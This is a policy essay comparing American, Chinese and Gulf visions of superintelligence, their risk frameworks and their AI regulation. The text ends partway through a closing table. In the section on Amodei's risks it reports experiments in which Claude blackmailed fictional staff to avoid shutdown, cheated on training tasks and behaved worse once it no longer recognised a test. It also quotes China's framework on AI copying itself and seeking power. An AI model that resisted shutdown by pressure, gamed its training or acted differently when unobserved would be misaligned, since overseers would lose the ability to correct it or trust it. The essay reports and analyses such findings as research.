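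Researchers at Georgetown's CSET take that research more seriously than most. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues found that prominent Chinese scientists doubted that larger language models alone would lead to AGI. The state was supporting other approaches, including brain-inspired AI and "embodied" systems that learn by acting in the world. If one of these approaches succeeded with less computing power, China's chip shortage would matter less, and comparing data centres would be a poor guide to the country's ambitions.

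Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, favours systems that learn many tasks from little data, guided by values of their own. In March 2023 he proposed that China give AGI the same priority it had once given its nuclear weapons and first satellite. He made the proposal as a scientist and a member of a national advisory body, and the government has announced nothing on that scale.

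Later in 2025, Hannas, Chang and a colleague argued that Wuhan's use of AI in industry, commerce and public administration was itself a possible path to AGI, because the systems would become smarter as they learned from real data. If so, there is less of a choice between diffusion and AGI than is commonly claimed, and the AI+ Initiative would pursue both.

This theory is difficult to test because almost any use of AI produces data. It would gain support if systems that learned from Wuhan's factories and streets also improved at unrelated tasks, but there is little public evidence of that so far. The research does show that Chinese institutions want general AI and have money to pursue it. However, a state that funds many approaches may be hedging and have no single plan.

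### The Gulf governments

The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not make superintelligence a target in their national strategies. But Abu Dhabi has invested, through MGX, in OpenAI and other labs that are trying to build extremely powerful AI, and is providing the site for the Stargate UAE data centre.

These investments don't require a belief in superintelligence. A sovereign fund can profit if OpenAI becomes a successful software company, and a data centre can earn rent from ordinary chatbots. If the labs build superintelligence, the Gulf states will have helped to pay for it without adopting it as a national goal.

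### Is the race mostly an American story?

The Chinese government's intentions matter so much to American strategists because some of them think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all others. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". According to the doctrine, recursive self-improvement would turn a small lead into one no rival could close. The leader could then use its AI systems to invent weapons and defences that left even a nuclear-armed rival helpless. Strategists call this a "decisive strategic advantage".

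If superintelligence would give the first country to build it lasting dominance, it would be reckless to ignore a Chinese attempt. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, finds little sign that Beijing is making one. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat. He still finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

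Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that America had to win, wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised for AGI. That wording implies it had not yet done so.

Rendall and colleagues largely agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that China doesn't talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also question whether Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China.

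Wu's speech shows that a leading Chinese company wants superintelligence, so talk of building it is no longer mainly American. This complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument but does not refute it, because the argument is about a national race for geopolitical dominance. Wu spoke for a company and described a technology that would help people before it surpassed them.

Dan Wang questions the doctrine for a different reason. He doubts that a lead would last, since China is behind but not by years, and he points out that America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. He thinks the two countries should also compete over how well companies and workers use AI, which is close to the aim of the AI+ Initiative.

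The story of a race to superintelligence could still become true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that America is racing. A Chinese official who reads that America is "in a race for Super Intelligence" has to decide whether the White House means superintelligence or merely AI. An official responsible for national security may prefer the more threatening interpretation.

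### Conviction, scarcity or concealment?

Three explanations could account for the Chinese government's restraint. Its leaders may be convinced that applications matter more, they may lack the chips for anything more ambitious, or they may be hiding a larger programme.

There is good evidence that China's leaders prioritise applications over superintelligence out of conviction. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi told officials to develop AI with a strong focus on applications. That fits the government's wider effort to raise productivity and cope with an ageing population. If this explanation is right and chips became plentiful, the state would direct most of the new supply to hospitals, factories and cheap public services. Future plans would still set targets for adoption but not for superintelligence.

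Scarcity explains companies' behaviour better than the state's. In his 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, though he has also complained that the company can't afford to train the largest models. Planners who know that China is short of chips have good reason not to set a target they would probably miss. With enough chips, Chinese labs would train much larger models, and the government might turn its vague wish to explore general AI into a programme with a budget and a deadline.

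If Chinese labs train larger models, however, that alone will not show that a chip shortage was keeping the government from pursuing superintelligence. Alibaba wants superintelligence regardless of what its government believes, and would use more chips if it could get them. Observers could tell the two explanations apart only by watching what the state funds and which goals it sets for its own institutes.

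Beijing chose to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect domestic chipmakers. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could get. The decision is easier to explain if Beijing expects a long competition in which supplying its own chips matters more than speed, though it could still want AGI eventually.

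A secret Chinese programme would leave different traces. During the Second World War, American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov recognised the silence as a sign of a bomb project. A secret Chinese programme might similarly draw leading researchers away from public work and stop them from releasing their best methods. If chips became plentiful, many would go to sites that no company acknowledged, and satellites could see the power lines and cooling equipment there.

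The leading Chinese labs still publish technical reports and release many of their models, and a secret project would have to take scarce chips from companies that badly need them. This makes a very large hidden programme unlikely today, but a smaller military one could exist without outsiders noticing. More chips would make concealment easier, because the state could supply both the companies and a secret project.

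Conviction and scarcity probably work together, since officials may come to believe in a strategy they first adopted out of necessity. Their beliefs could also change quickly if an American lab built something clearly superintelligent.

### The call for a ban

Many people in both countries do not want anyone to build superintelligence yet. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban would not affect most of the AI+ Initiative.

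The American signers came from across the political spectrum and included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. The Chinese signers included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. More than 100,000 people later added their names, but the heads of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba were not among the prominent signers.

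Yao and Zhang signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit China. But Yao is well connected, and Xi sent him a personal letter in 2024. Within a month, Wu promised superintelligence and Yao asked the world to prohibit it, and apparently neither was punished. This suggests that the Party had not settled on a public position on superintelligence, or did not yet think the question important enough to need one.

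The statement's conditions would be difficult to apply. Scientists might not be able to agree that superintelligence was controllable without testing something close to it, which the ban might forbid. Public consent would be hard to establish in China, where people cannot freely campaign against a technology the government supports. The signers did not say who would judge either condition, or how countries would check that others were obeying the ban.

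Governments have not taken up the proposal, but according to Giella, Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in December 2026 and asked Congress to ban superintelligence. A bill would need its own definition of the term, because the White House now uses "super intelligence" so broadly that a ban would also cover chatbots and spam filters.

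## Where do catastrophic and social risks stand in each vision?

The people who want to ban superintelligence fear that nobody could control it. Company leaders and governments that want to keep developing AI also write about its dangers, but they disagree about which are serious and who should deal with them. Catastrophic risks involve harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse, and are existential if they threaten humanity's survival or its control of its own future. Social risks include unemployment, inequality, disinformation and political unrest.

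China's most detailed official list of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have issued ethical principles for AI, separate from their national strategies. The table lists the risks in these texts, the executives' essays, the American AI Action Plan and the AI+ Opinions, in roughly the order they appear in each.

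| Text | Risks | Who is responsible | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Lost jobs, misaligned AI, concentrated control | AI developers, with society setting broad limits | Solve alignment, then spread superintelligence widely |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI that turns on people, terrorism, seizure of power, lost jobs and concentrated wealth, unforeseen effects | AI companies and democratic governments | Better training and testing, transparency laws, chip export controls, taxes |
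| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Lost jobs, harm to communities near data centres, cyberattacks and biological weapons, tyranny, foreign leadership, loss of control | People and institutions that check one another | Superintelligence for everyone |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Political bias in models, lost jobs, unpredictable models, deepfakes, cyberattacks, biological weapons | Federal agencies, with voluntary help from companies | Research, retraining, testing, screening of DNA orders |
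| AI+ Opinions, August 2025 | Lost jobs, opaque models, false statements, bias | Government, with industry self-discipline | Skills training, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
| China's Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Technical flaws, misuse, effects on society, including lost jobs and loss of control | Developers, service providers, users and regulators | Technical safeguards, standards, grading of risks, emergency stops |
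| UAE and Saudi principles | Mainly bias, loss of privacy, unsafe or opaque systems | Organisations that develop or use AI | Human oversight and voluntary good practice |

The order in which Amodei and Zuckerberg discuss risks is weak evidence of their priorities. Amodei starts with loss of control and puts jobs fourth, but he thinks the seizure of power, his third risk, probably deserves substantially more worry than terrorism, his second. Zuckerberg starts with jobs and discusses control of AI last, though he calls it the "ultimate question".

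### Altman's two steps

Altman wants developers to solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but works against what they want in the long run. Once AI is aligned, he expects society to make plenty of mistakes with it and learn from them quickly.

The order makes sense, because a flaw is easier to fix before billions of people depend on a system. But Altman doesn't explain how anyone would know when the first step was complete, or who would decide. In practice, OpenAI has taken both steps at once, releasing each new model to hundreds of millions of people while its alignment research continues. This is reasonable for models that can do only limited damage, since users find problems that researchers miss. It is much riskier for a model that could help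 cause a catastrophe, because people might not survive a mistake to learn from it. Altman's essay does not mention biological weapons.

His November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence fits his two steps better than the essay did, because such limits would create points where someone had to check whether the safeguards were good enough.

### Amodei's five risks

Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country appears in about 2027 with 50 million people, each of whom is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinks ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would first want to know whether the country was hostile.

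Amodei rejects two common answers. The first is that AI will only ever do what its makers train it to do. He cites experiments in which models did otherwise. In one, Anthropic's Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Other companies' models did the same. In another, Claude cheated on training tasks after researchers had told it not to, and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had come to see itself as a bad person. The researchers solved this by giving it permission to cheat.

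Amodei argues that models develop many strange behaviours, that some of these will be persistent and destructive, and that a sufficiently capable model with such a behaviour could threaten humanity. Others make the stronger claim that training will inevitably teach AI to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Amodei objects that this assumes a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

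Readers on LessWrong, a forum that reposted the essay, disagreed about Amodei's answer to the pessimists. One argued that the way the world works makes power useful whatever a model's personality, so any system able to achieve very hard goals will tend to seek it. Another defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent that has learned to think about code when asked for code, and never considers taking over the world to finish the job. The behaviour of current models mostly supports the defender, but the critic's argument is about much more powerful systems, which nobody has been able to test.

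A third reader found a weakness in Amodei's evidence. He dismisses the objection that the blackmail experiment was artificial, yet he also worries that models recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, identified some of its tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it no longer treated the situation as a test, it behaved worse. This suggests that good results in safety tests are less reassuring than they look, but it doesn't show that the blackmail experiment was realistic.

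Amodei proposes training models on a written set of values, studying their internal workings, monitoring them in use and publishing any problems. He also wants laws that require every leading company to disclose its safety practices, with stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg thinks Altman's first step is a mistake. In the essay Meta published in August 2026, he argues that people want incompatible things, so no single superintelligence could be good to all of them. He would give each person an agent that shares its owner's goals, within legal and safety limits, and let the agents check one another. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

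The example is a good argument against a monopoly, but it doesn't prove that wide distribution is enough. Meta plans to auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer. Austin (2026), formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, adds in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access.

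The agents may also fail to check one another. Seven months earlier, Amodei had answered a version of the argument that they would. Companies train their models in similar ways, he wrote, so the models may go wrong in similar ways at the same time. Even if rival governments checked each other, each could still use AI to repress its own people.

Zuckerberg claims that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests, because people won't adopt agents they don't trust. But Altman gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI. Billions of people use such feeds, many of them run by Meta, so widespread use may not show that an AI system is aligned with its users' interests.

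Zuckerberg is more candid about AI that improves itself, accepting that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt and so outweigh everyone else combined. His solution is for companies to build so much computing capacity that the "significant majority" can serve people's own goals. By his own figure, a majority would not be nearly enough, because a system 100 times as efficient would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match the other 99%. People's agents could keep up only if they received the same improvements almost immediately. Zuckerberg expects innovations to spread within months, but a self-improving system could be far ahead again by then.

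Meta's conduct has not helped Zuckerberg's case. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Austin notes that Meta is spending tens of millions of dollars to oppose political candidates who favour AI regulation, although elected governments are among the institutions meant to keep companies in check. Under the one new check Zuckerberg has offered on himself, Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them, but he still controls most of the shareholder votes that elect those directors.

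### Does wide access protect against a biological attack?

Wide access to AI models helps most when defenders can use the same tool as attackers. A model that finds a flaw in a program can also help to repair it, and attacks that exploit the flaw stop working once people install the repair. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open models to patch its systems after a security incident. Even in cybersecurity, he wants defenders to have a head start, and proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems.

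Nobody can patch the human body so quickly. Amodei points out that a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and vaccinate huge numbers of people. Having an agent as capable as the attacker's does little to help someone who is already infected.

Amodei mainly fears that AI will extend the ability to kill beyond the kind of person who now has it. Anyone who can make a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. A capable model could guide an angry person without that training through each step. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. If one user in 100 million wanted to start an epidemic, a service with three billion users would have 30 such users.

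Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is no money in it. He would change his approach if harmful examples began to appear. That record is only partly reassuring, because for most of that time AI could not supply the skill people lacked. Waiting for examples is also dangerous, because the first one could kill millions and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

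Amodei raises a better objection to his own argument. Most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and an epidemic could easily infect whoever started it. He thinks an immediate attack is unlikely, but that the risk becomes serious over several years and millions of users.

Zuckerberg argues more convincingly that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. Amodei also supports mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. However, suppliers' screening was weak when MIT researchers tested it. In the study, which Amodei cites, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

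Wide access to powerful AI is therefore poor protection against biological attack, but preventing such attacks need not mean keeping the technology from the public. Anthropic uses a separate program to detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. This adds close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models and leaves people free to use them for almost everything else. Zuckerberg also wants labs to keep reducing biological risks in their models, so the two men disagree less about this than their essays suggest.

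These filters work only while the company runs the model. Another reader on LessWrong complained that Amodei never discusses open-weight models, which users can run without any filter. The omission matters more now that the best open models are only months behind the closed ones.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In his January essay, Amodei argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. Anthropic changed its safety policy accordingly on 24 February 2026, removing a promise it had made in the first version in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

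Anthropic said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that Anthropic had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

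Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

Anthropic's reasoning holds if it would lose its influence by pausing and if its rivals are less careful. The reasoning is also very convenient, because there will nearly always be a less careful rival. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it would apply even when pausing put the company at a disadvantage. Dropping it may also affect other companies. GovAI notes that such company policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

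The decision shows that Anthropic will accept some costs for safety but no longer promises to accept the largest one. It does not show that Amodei's warnings are insincere. Quartz described his essay as partly marketing, but a company that cared only about sales would probably not pay for filters that no law requires. Amodei calls stopping AI "untenable", mainly because authoritarian countries would carry on. One LessWrong reader pointed out that he never compares the difficulty of slowing down with the difficulty of surviving if nobody does.

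### The American and Gulf governments

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan does not discuss AI escaping human control, the first of Amodei's risks. It acknowledges that developers do not fully understand how the most advanced models work, but treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. It proposes research on how to understand and control models.

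The plan is more concrete about biological weapons. Officials wanted to require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. That would close part of the gap described in the MIT study, but it would not cover buyers who receive no federal money. On jobs, the plan offers better data and retraining.

American officials' plan also treated political bias as a risk of AI. It called for the government to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias", and to remove references to misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk. The purchasing rule affects far fewer products than Chinese censorship does, because American companies can still sell other customers a model the government dislikes. The plan is a poor guide to what officials have done since April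 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model made them much more interested in testing for dangerous abilities.

Gulf governments have written the least about catastrophe. The UAE's 2024 AI charter and Saudi Arabia's 2023 AI ethics principles concentrate on fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. Saudi officials sort AI systems into four levels of risk, from little or none to unacceptable, but mostly have present-day uses in mind. Both governments nonetheless signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. The Emirati company G42 has published a safety policy that covers biological threats and cyberattacks.

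A country that buys most of its advanced AI from abroad may reasonably expect the developer to make it safe. That expectation will be harder to justify once Abu Dhabi has some of the world's largest data centres, because a model that escaped control could be running in one of them.

### China's warning about loss of control

China's Framework 2.0 was much blunter about losing control of AI than the White House had been two months earlier. It says nobody can rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the passage in the state-run China Daily. This view is closer to that of the American pessimists than to Amodei's, though Framework 2.0 presents the scenario only as a possibility and does not explain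 how it would come about.

The drafters want people to keep the final say at critical stages, and suggest "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Such controls are useful when an operator can reach the faulty system, but would do much less against the danger the drafters describe, which is AI that has already copied itself elsewhere.

The drafters want developers to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This suits China's open-weight models better than Anthropic's filters would, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned, even when a criminal runs it on their own computer. But, as the drafters recognise, users can train an open model further or connect it to a search tool. The drafters also warn that open models will make it easier for criminals to build malicious ones, but the only remedy they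 propose is better assessment of security flaws. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this remedy unsatisfying.

The list of social risks is just as wide and includes emotional dependence on chatbots, weaker independent thinking, and data centres that use too much electricity, land and water. The drafters also expect a "marked decline in demand for traditional labor".

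The standards committee and the national computer emergency centre published the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities took part. Although the framework is not binding, Sheehan and Singer think it is meant mainly for Chinese officials and companies rather than foreign readers, partly because the first version quickly led to work on national standards. Ten days after publishing the second version, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

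Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that the term translated as "loss of control" has no settled definition in Chinese writing on AI. It can mean that a system stops following its rules or that people lose the ability to manage it. The framework also applies the term to knowledge about weapons, where the danger is that terrorists will obtain it while the AI does exactly what they ask. Counting every mention as a warning about rogue AI would therefore overstate how much the drafters wrote about that risk.

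### One word for safety and regime security

The Chinese word anquan causes more confusion than any other term because it can mean either "safety" or "security". It means "safety" in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework and "security" in the name of the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. It appears twice in the Chinese title of one national standard, whose English translators rendered it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety".

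That standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Its list of the main risks in training data and AI output begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A Chinese company that promises to make its model anquan may therefore be promising, among other things, that the model won't criticise the Party, whereas an English reader would expect "basic safety requirements" to be about preventing accidents or crime. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research showing that political requirements have become more common in such standards.

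The Party has also widened its idea of national security to cover technology, data, food, energy and biology, according to China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*. Almost any problem with AI can therefore count as a security problem. Officials can cite security when they try to stop a chatbot from inventing medical advice, and also when they try to stop it from discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

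The AI+ Opinions treat AI as both a source of danger and a means of control. The State Council wants to prevent opaque and biased models, but also to use AI to help with public security, identify information online, and maintain and "shape" national security. A surveillance system could be reliable enough to count as safe in the engineering sense and still make life more dangerous for dissidents.

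Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, uses anquan mostly in the political sense. According to Trivium China (2026), he wrote in April 2026 that the use of AI in the Iran war showed its tremendous impact on future warfare, and he called for national security work to move from reaction to early warning and "proactive shaping". In September he warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and could threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security.

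### Is Beijing unworried about jobs and rogue AI?

VandeHei, who reported Chen's September warning for Axios, concluded that China worries little about lost jobs or rogue AI that could end humanity, and that the regime worries most about AI turning against it.

He is wrong about jobs, as China's policies on AI and employment show. A year before he wrote, the framework's drafters had also predicted that demand for labour would fall.

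He is wrong about what Chinese experts and officials have considered on rogue AI, but closer to the truth about what they enforce. The passage about AI competing with humanity for control comes from a non-binding document. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. They also judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks.

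VandeHei's ranking also separates these worries, but for the Party they overlap. Millions of unemployed graduates could threaten its rule, and AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. An official who cared only about staying in power would still have good reason to fear both. But such an official might accept a much larger risk to the public than to the Party. Regulators already require AI companies to test for forbidden political content before releasing a chatbot to the public. A similar requirement to test whether a model could evade human control would be much stronger evidence of concern about rogue AI than another warning.

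## What rules and public checks come with each vision?

A Chinese company needs official clearance before it can offer a chatbot to the public, while an American company usually does not. However, US federal officials intervened in two releases in 2026, and some states now require the largest developers to account for the dangers of their models. The Gulf monarchies have few binding rules on AI, and a handful of people can change them.

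### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China has no single AI law. Companies must follow various measures, laws and mandatory standards for different kinds of AI, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. In July 2026 China's planning agency, the NDRC, promised to speed up work on a general law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly digest of the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree.

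For chatbots, the most important rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services for the public in China, so a lab needs no clearance to train a model for research or use it only inside the company. Companies must file any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and submit it to a security assessment. In practice, this requirement applies to all public-facing generative AI, according to Pandaily's *Beijing Adds 23 New Generative AI Services to Compliance Registry*.

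A company starts by testing its own model. Under the 2024 technical document behind the current national standard, it needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Staff draw 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's history and political system, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

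The company then files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and its generative AI service with the administration's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing". Officials can put questions to the model themselves before the service joins the national list, so filing works much like a licence, despite its name.

By the end of February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed national filing in China (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*). Another 481 apps, built on models that others had already filed, had gone through a simpler local registration. Companies completed 446 of the national filings, more than half, in 2025 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). Foreign companies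 need clearance too, and Apple and Samsung were among seven providers of AI on phones that completed filing in July 2026.

### Safety, censorship and industrial policy

Chinese regulators use the same rules for several purposes. Since September 2025, for example, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden marks in the files. A label can warn a pensioner that a video of a doctor is fake. The hidden mark identifies the service that made the file, so it could also help officials trace a satirical video of a Party leader.

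Some of the rules would be popular in any country. Five agencies' measures on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026, about seven months after the first draft. According to Merits & Tree, companies may not deliberately blur the line between person and machine, design a chatbot to replace its users' social lives, or exploit someone's age or illness to sell them things. They also can't avoid liability by claiming that the machine acted on its own. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) adds that they may not give users' conversations to third parties.

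Enforcement also mixes these aims. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, which can be used for censorship, while MiniMax stopped people from using its AI to write viruses. The 14,000 products are about eleven times the number of services and apps on the registers in February, so a lot of AI appears to reach the Chinese public without clearance, though many of these products may have been very small.

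Local governments also treat the register as a measure of industrial success. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city has more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total. Officials there offer companies one-on-one guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Officials who want the total to rise have a reason to be lenient about ordinary flaws, but leniency about political content is much more dangerous for their careers. These incentives probably make the system stricter on censorship than on safety.

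### American rules in late 2026

Altman wants society to set "broad bounds" for AI. Congress, however, has passed no general law on AI, and in late September 2026 the only measure it could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

State legislatures have done more. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers must also give the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. China's filing rules don't cover such models. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with the country's first requirement for yearly independent audits. Merits & Tree puts the three states' combined share of the American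 AI market at about 40%, and building separate models for individual states is impractical, so these laws come close to a national standard.

The state laws are close to what Amodei asked for, and Anthropic supported California's. But they set only loose bounds, because they mostly require companies to disclose and check their own safety plans, without limiting how much danger is acceptable. People in Wyoming also had no vote on these laws.

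The Trump administration wants fewer state rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only a court or Congress can overturn them. Two proposals in Congress would limit state AI laws in exchange for federal rules. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating the development of models for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would create a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws.

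The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is using its long-standing power to police unfair and deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can treat a company's claim as deception if the company advertises a safeguard that it knows doesn't work, but the agency would have a much harder time acting against a company that released a dangerous model and described the dangers honestly.

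The FTC also has political aims. In July it proposed to treat a company as deceptive if it promised objective answers while secretly steering them for ideological reasons. This would give US officials, like Chinese officials, some influence over chatbots' answers about politics. But the FTC would have to show that the company had misled its customers, and the company could fight the case in court. The agency's independence is in doubt because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

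### What the new Congress could change

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The poll result doesn't show what those voters wanted, since someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about extinction could give the same answer.

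Democratic senators are already competing over AI policy. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading companies and liability for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men asking for a plan. He suggested a special Senate committee on AI and said the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement, which Altman's forecast relies on (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

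A law will be difficult to pass. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and two thirds of the House. Londono (2026), writing from a libertarian position in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this difficulty because the threat of a veto should push Congress towards lighter rules.

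Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that visions of AI narrow governments' choice of rules to extremes. Yet Hickenlooper's letter covers entry-level jobs, water for farmers, biological risks, open-source innovation and runaway AI. American politicians seem to borrow from several visions at once, at least when seeking votes.

### Light rules in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have no general AI law. Companies must obey laws on data protection and cybercrime, but the two governments' ethical principles for AI are voluntary. Officials prefer to let companies try a technology before regulating it. Under a 2018 law, the UAE's cabinet can grant temporary licences for innovations that existing law doesn't cover. In October 2025 the Chinese company WeRide received a permit to run taxis in Abu Dhabi without a safety driver. Saudi Arabia published a draft law that year under which foreign governments and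 companies could run data centres in the kingdom under their own countries' laws.

Test zones let officials learn from a small trial before they write permanent rules. They work well if the regulator is willing to end a trial that goes badly, which is harder when the regulator's superiors own the company. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI policy as well as G42 and MGX. In Saudi Arabia, the data and AI authority would have to act if a Humain system harmed people, but it answers to the crown prince, who also chairs Humain.

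The UAE regulates companies lightly but restricts critics. It punishes people who spread "rumours" online, and in September 2025 its media regulator warned against using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval.

### Who can challenge each vision?

| | United States | China | Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Can replace lawmakers, but not chief executives | Have no competitive national elections | Cannot replace the rulers |
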